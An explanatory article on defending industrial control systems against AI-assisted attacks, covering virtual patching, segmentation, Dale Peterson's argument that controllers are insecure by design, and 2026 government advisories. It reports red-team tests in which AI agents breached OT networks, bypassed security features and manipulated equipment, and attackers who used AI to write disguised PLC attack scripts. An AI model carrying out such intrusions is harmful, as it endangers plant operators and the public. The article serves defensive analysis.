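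With the open62541 flaw, for example, a firewall could multiply the dimensions stated in each message, using integers wide enough not to overflow, and drop any message whose product was too large. This would not require changing the controller's software or stopping the plant. But the firewall can't read messages on an encrypted connection without the key, and someone has to know about the flaw to write the rule. Micro-segmentation works without that knowledge because it stops unauthorised machines from reaching the device.

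AI could help by writing blocking rules faster. Palo Alto Networks' *Protecting OT Environments from Frontier AI-Powered Attacks Starts with Operational Risk Prioritization* (2026) describes a product that identifies the flaws most likely to disrupt a plant, matches them to known attack patterns and automatically generates the rules. If it works as described, plants could have a working control within hours of a warning instead of days, even if they can't install the patch until the next outage.

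Palo Alto Networks is advertising its own firewalls here, and its evidence does not show how many attacks on a vulnerable controller they would stop. The evidence comes from an outside laboratory's test, in which its product blocked 69% more of one kind of hidden traffic between malware and the attackers who control it than competing products did.

Automatic rules are also risky, because a firewall that mistakes a legitimate command for an attack could interrupt the process it protects. The CISA and Australian Signals Directorate's *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* warns more generally that AI in these systems can gradually stop matching the process or bypass safety procedures.

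Lee doubts that full physical separation lasts, though it sounds safer than any filter. Staff and contractors set up temporary connections to move data or make a quick repair, and these often become semi-permanent. Lee still considers an approved patch the best option where an owner can install one.

### Rehearsing attacks

Owners can check whether such controls work by attacking their own systems, or preferably a model of them. Specialists imitate a known attacker step by step, note what the defences missed, change the defences and repeat the attack. Repeating it is expensive when experts have to rebuild the attack by hand.

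In the summer of 2025, researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, had Claude reconstruct a cyberattack on a realistic model of a water treatment plant. They gave it ready-made attack tools and described in ordinary language the attack it should imitate. They estimated that Claude took three hours, where a person would have needed several weeks, according to Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*. When a tool for bypassing a Windows security feature failed, Claude switched to another known method.

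A plant that can repeat an attack in an afternoon can test every change to its firewall rules, which helps even without a patch. But the experiment was only a proof of concept. Anthropic, which sells the model, reports how much time the laboratory saved but gives no example of a weakness the laboratory then fixed. The experiment used Claude Sonnet 4, which newer models overtook long ago, so current models should do better, both for plants and for attackers who want to practise.

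AI may speed up investigations too. The OT security firm Insane Cyber says in *From 120 Hours to 10 Minutes* that a model made a solid first pass through a real industrial investigation in about ten minutes. The firm's best analyst would have needed roughly 120 hours for the whole investigation, so the two times don't cover the same work.

### Whether the protections stop an AI attacker

All of this assumes the protections hold, and AI may be as good at getting round a firewall as at exploiting a controller. The consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton tested AI attackers in an isolated OT laboratory and published the results in October 2026. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the models met every objective in eight scenarios. From a foothold at the edge of the network, they reached the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes.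 *Booz Allen tests reveal AI breached industrial controls in 16 minutes* (Daws, 2026) adds that they manipulated physical equipment.

Townsend describes the models adapting when something blocked them, so they met some resistance. How far the result counts against Lee's advice depends on what blocked them. A weak password is a much smaller obstacle than a boundary that admits only two named machines and inspects everything they send. A laboratory test can show that a model can complete the whole sequence against one set of defences, but not how often the same attack would succeed in working plants, which differ in layout, equipment and how closely people watch them.

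Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes an earlier test in which 18 models attacked a defended office network. Without supporting software, only Claude Mythos gained full control, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*. Booz Allen scored the models from traffic records, security logs and intrusion sensors, so the attacks left traces that a defender could have seen.

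It is less certain that anyone would have reacted in time. *Reimagining Cyber for a Faster Fight* describes other Booz Allen research in which a conventional security team took 45 minutes to get from the first alert to a commander's approval, while an AI attacker needed six minutes to take over the network. Monitoring that depends on a person's approval would have been far too slow, but a rule that already blocks the connection needs no approval.

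AI also makes it easy for an attacker to keep trying. If a filter stops 90% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 22 attempts gets through is about 90%. Real attempts are not independent, and each failure may raise an alarm, but a filter that misses some attacks will still do worse against an AI that keeps trying than against a person who gives up. By contrast, a firewall rule that refuses every connection from an unauthorised machine works as well on the hundredth attempt as on the first, as long as the firewall itself is sound.

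Booz Allen has an interest in alarming results. ExecutiveBiz reported that, alongside its August report, the company launched a product that lures attacking AI away from real systems and called for enforceable deadlines for infrastructure operators to show they are ready for AI attacks. Cisco and Palo Alto Networks have the opposite incentive, to persuade owners that a firewall will be enough.

A plant cannot run unless some machines are allowed to send commands to the controller. An attacker who takes over one of them can send ordinary commands to open a valve or stop a pump. Even a virtual patch that filtered out every exploit would not block these commands, because they contain no exploit.

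## The case that patching speed is not what decides industrial security

Dale Peterson, a consultant who founded the industrial security conference S4, has argued for years that most controllers will carry out ordinary commands no matter who sends them. He estimates that over 90% of the protocols that computers use to communicate with programmable logic controllers (PLCs) are insecure by design. The designers of these protocols deliberately left out any cryptographic check of who sent a message or what it contains.

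A fully patched controller still accepts commands from anyone who can reach it, so an attacker with that access "does not need a vulnerability to accomplish his goal", as Peterson put it in an older set of slides, *It's My Job To Secure Our Control Systems Should I Patch?*. For this reason, Peterson (2025) concludes in *Create Prioritized Security Patching Categories* that patching all OT equipment every month or quarter takes a lot of work and typically reduces risk very little.

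Peterson still recommends some patching. Peterson's *Develop an OT Security Patching Program and Schedule* (2025) recommends spending about three quarters of the effort on the few machines that receive traffic from outside the OT network. Most of the remaining equipment would get about a quarter of the effort or none. Machines in the lowest category would get updates only during major planned outages, and only to keep them supportable.

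### What this implies for AI

Peterson made this argument before Mythos Preview existed, so applying it to AI is an inference and not his own forecast. If he is right, AI-written fixes for controllers are less useful than defenders hope, because a plant that installed one the day it came out would still have a controller that anyone on the network could command.

AI-found flaws would also matter less than the pessimists fear. In the earlier example, a faster exploit lengthened a plant's exposure to one flaw from 276 days to 299. A controller that is insecure by design has been open to commands since engineers connected it, so the extra 23 days add little danger. An attacker who can already send commands has little reason to spend hours and hundreds of dollars adapting an exploit with AI, as Forescout did in the experiment described in *Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds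 of Dollars* (Kovacs, 2026).

The value of a patch depends on whether an attacker can reach the device and whether the device checks who is giving it orders.

| | Device obeys any command | Device checks the sender |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker cannot reach it | Patch adds little | Patch adds little |
| Attacker can reach it | Patch removes one way in, but commands still work | Patch may remove the only way in |

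Peterson's argument concerns equipment in the left-hand column, but some newer equipment belongs in the right-hand one. OPC UA, the standard that the open62541 library implements, lets a device verify which machine it is talking to if the owner has turned that feature on. A flaw in the library could then let an attacker bypass the check, and the patch would matter a great deal. An exploit can also do things that an ordinary command might not be able to do, such as hiding a change from the plant's operators.

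### How few industrial flaws attackers use

Dragos sorts industrial vulnerabilities by how urgently owners need to act. Dragos' *Launched* (2026), which introduces its annual review, puts 3% of the vulnerabilities for 2025 in the group that needed immediate action and 71% in the one that could wait for the next maintenance period or a compensating control. Dragos judged that the remaining 27% did not justify the effort of fixing them. (The figures add up to 101% because of rounding.) Attackers were actively exploiting 4%. Peterson cites a Dragos estimate that the urgent group was also 3% in 2023.

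Other counts are even lower. EmberOT, another OT security company, counted 29 weaponised flaws among 2,203 rated high or critical, or about 1.3%. The French technology site Clubic reported in November that VulnCheck's figure for software of all kinds stayed near 1.4% in 2026 while the number of recorded flaws more than doubled.

If the total number of flaws doubles and attackers exploit the same share of them, the number of exploited flaws doubles too. Someone who looks after a plant's internet-facing equipment might then have twice as many urgent patches to install, even though each new flaw is no more likely to be dangerous than earlier ones. The Dragos figures also describe 2025, before models like Mythos Preview, so they cannot show whether AI has since changed what attackers do with industrial flaws.

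The exploited share is probably too low, because it leaves out attacks that nobody noticed. Dragos found adequate network monitoring in only 46% of the industrial sites it assessed, and 30% of its incident investigations began with an operational problem that the owner could not explain.

The data on how intruders get in support Peterson more directly. Of all the incidents Dragos has responded to, 73% involved compromised credentials for a remote-access connection or for the intermediate computer through which staff enter the industrial network. An intruder with a working password doesn't need to exploit a software flaw to get through that entry point. Dragos' *OT Vulnerability Management* adds that intruders typically start in systems connected to the plant and then move inward. Yet only 22% of industrial advisories concern the boundary with the office network, while 73% concern equipment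 deep inside the plant, so most of the patches are for machines that attackers reach last, if at all.

Many attacks that stop production never touch a controller. According to Peterson, the most common cause of a cyber-related outage is ransomware on the company's office network. Dragos thinks companies often misclassify ransomware attacks as "IT incidents" when the encrypted machines were Windows servers running the plant's control software. Without those servers, operators cannot see or control equipment that still works. Dragos counted 3,300 industrial organisations hit by ransomware groups in 2025.

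This disagreement matters for patching because Peterson's argument is strong for controllers but weaker for the ordinary computers around them. A Windows server runs software that criminals already know how to attack, and once the control-system supplier approves the patch, the owner can usually patch the server sooner than a PLC.

### The attacks of 2026

On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, US agencies including the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA) warned of attacks on PLCs by hackers linked to Iran. The attackers had tampered with controllers in some cases, according to Tom's Hardware's *US cybersecurity agency issues an urgent alert*. Forescout cites recent attacks on US water facilities that needed no sophisticated exploit. The first steps listed in the World Economic Forum's *Cyberattacks target US infrastructure* (2026) are removing devices from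 the public internet, requiring a second proof of identity at login and watching for unusual traffic. These steps help owners control or observe access to a device without removing any flaw from it.

The campaign grew over the summer. The agencies first named controllers from Rockwell Automation, and CISA later added Schneider Electric and Siemens. TechRadar's *Hackers are using evolved capabilities in AI-generated malware* reports that an attack in July hit the OT of 30 community water systems in Minnesota, with signs of Iranian involvement.

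In August, five US agencies reported that attackers had searched for Siemens controllers exposed to the internet and used AI to write scripts for attacking them (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, 2026). The scripts looked like legitimate monitoring tools and could read and change a controller's memory and program. The agencies wrote that AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to develop working tools.

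Unpatched flaws were one way in, but the attackers did not always need them. The advisory describes controllers running outdated software with known, serious vulnerabilities. It also describes controllers set up with minimal or no authentication, a weakness that a firmware update would not have fixed.

*U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs*, from the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, describes mainly reconnaissance and testing, with no confirmed destructive attacks. The agencies judged that the attackers were probably studying their targets and preparing for later disruption. The activity shows what attackers can attempt with AI's help, but not yet how much damage they can do.

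The agencies' August advice partly supports both sides. They told owners to apply critical patches as soon as possible, starting with controllers that face the internet, and to test updates before using them in production. They also told owners to take every PLC off the internet, set passwords, restrict which workstations can program the controllers and watch for commands outside maintenance periods. Peterson would also patch exposed machines first. But the agencies want the latest firmware on controllers deep inside the plant too, where Peterson expects patches to achieve little.

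By autumn, attackers were using AI for whole intrusions. CISA said on 30 November that it had responded to "numerous" incidents in which attackers used AI agents to automate stages of an attack, some at critical infrastructure organisations. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) explains that these tools let attackers work faster, try more routes and reach more organisations, but do not change the techniques they use or the vulnerabilities they target. CISA recommends patching promptly and, where that is not feasible, removing the machine or protecting it another way.

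On 5 December the FBI warned of attack campaigns using AI tools that had been running since at least October. According to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026), the tools can automate an intrusion from the first scan to the theft of data, though people still direct the attacks. Constantin (2026), in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*, adds that the attacks chain several small misconfigurations until the attacker has administrator rights. Patches do not correct a badly configured account. The FBI advised organisations to revoke stolen credentials and isolate affected systems automatically, and to have staff review those actions afterwards.

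Neither warning gives much information about physical damage. The FBI named no victims and did not say how many incidents there were. Skinner (2026) notes in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that it also identified no attackers. CISA did not separate attempts from successful break-ins. The best-documented cases that The Hacker News lists involve cloud accounts and foreign ministries, so they are weak evidence about industrial plants. They do suggest that AI speeds up the attacks that come before any contact with an industrial controller.

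### Objections

Some attackers who specialise in industry depend on slow patching. One group that Dragos tracks, Azurite, targets the workstations where engineers change a controller's program. It quickly adopts exploits that others publish and uses them before owners have installed the patches. Another, Sylvanite, breaks in through devices at the edge of the network and hands its access to a group that then moves into industrial systems. If AI produces exploits within hours, groups like these will have more exploits to use.

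Peterson can accept this, because his priority category already contains machines that outsiders can reach. Patching speed then matters at the edge of the plant, where owners can often patch without stopping production, and the plant's 18-month outage schedule matters less. But owners cannot install a patch until the supplier releases one. In several investigations, Dragos reported flaws that attackers were already exploiting and waited more than 90 days for the supplier to disclose them, while attacks continued elsewhere.

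A harder objection is that OT attacks have so far had minimal impact despite decades of predicted disasters, as Peterson has pointed out. If most controllers obey anyone who reaches them, a shortage of vulnerabilities cannot explain that record. Part of the explanation is probably the effort of learning unfamiliar equipment. The security experts in Alspach's *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (2026) say AI is reducing that effort, and the August advisory describes attackers who used AI for this purpose.

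The pessimists could therefore be right about the danger even if they are wrong about patches. A model can help an attacker without finding any flaw, by explaining an unfamiliar controller and writing a script of valid commands. Attackers would still need a motive, and they would have to understand the industrial process as well as the controller to cause a particular kind of physical damage. Peterson's argument gives no reason to think these obstacles will stay as hard to overcome once attackers use AI.

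Attackers may also lose the easy routes. If owners take controllers off the internet and buy equipment that checks the sender of each command, attackers will have to break through firewalls, remote-access systems and the checks themselves. All of these are software, and a flaw in any of them could matter as much as an open controller does now. Peterson's argument would therefore weaken as the industry followed his advice, though this would take many years because industrial equipment lasts so long.

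Hospitals fit the argument less well. WannaCry infected diagnostic devices through a flaw in Windows, without anyone sending them commands. If the device makers had approved Microsoft's fix and hospitals had installed it before the attack, the worm could not have infected the devices through that flaw. Scanners and monitors also share networks with ordinary computers, so an attacker may break into one only to reach other systems. Some medical devices do resemble PLCs, and Claroty blamed insecure design for the Contec patient monitor's problems, but many are closer to old Windows computers with medical equipment attached.

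### What to pay for instead

Someone who accepts Peterson's view would spend less on patching controllers and more on limiting what an attacker can do with them. In *A Year In OT Security*, Peterson asks owners to assume that an attacker already controls the OT network and to identify events that would then cause deaths, severe damage or an environmental disaster. For each one, engineers look for a safeguard that would still work. A mechanical relief valve, for instance, opens when the pressure gets too high, whatever commands the controller receives. Peterson also wants engineers to isolate safety systems from the rest of the network if an attack could otherwise disable them, and calls this group of tasks the most important and "most rarely done" in OT security.

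Next, owners plan for recovery. They decide how quickly production must resume to avoid serious harm, then check whether they could meet that deadline if an attacker had compromised every networked device in the company. Backups need particular attention because industrial systems often have duplicate components that take over when one fails, so staff rarely need to restore a backup and may not know whether it works. They would need one after an attack that compromised both a component and its duplicate.

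A plant also needs a way to keep running when its office network is unsafe. Peterson calls this "island mode" and uses the example of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company that shut down its pipeline in 2021 after ransomware infected its office network. Owners who have practised separating the plant network from the office network can follow the FBI's advice on automatic isolation with less risk of stopping production.

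Many organisations could not manage without their control systems for long. In a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, only 15% of respondents said they could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published on 17 November 2026 by an industry group called the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, cites this figure. The report makes 18 recommendations, including stronger requirements for secure design, protection for equipment that nobody can patch and money for operators with few resources, according to the technology blog The IT Nerd (2026).

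Manual operation gives staff time to restore a failed control system. If they can run a water plant by hand for two days and rebuilding its control system takes five, the plant is down for three days. More trained operators, local gauges and hand-operated valves could shorten that gap, as could faster restoration from backups. These measures help whether the cause is an AI-written exploit, a stolen password or a failed update. Manual operation doesn't suit every process, however. Fast production lines, for example, can't be run by hand.

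John Strand, owner of the security company Black Hills Information Security, told The IT Nerd that everything in the coalition's report was good advice that the industry needed 15 or 20 years ago. He complained that such reports underestimate the problem of old equipment, some of which owners cannot even isolate without seriously disrupting operations. Backups and practice drills largely avoid this difficulty, but fitting a relief valve or separating a safety system may have to wait for the same outage as a patch.
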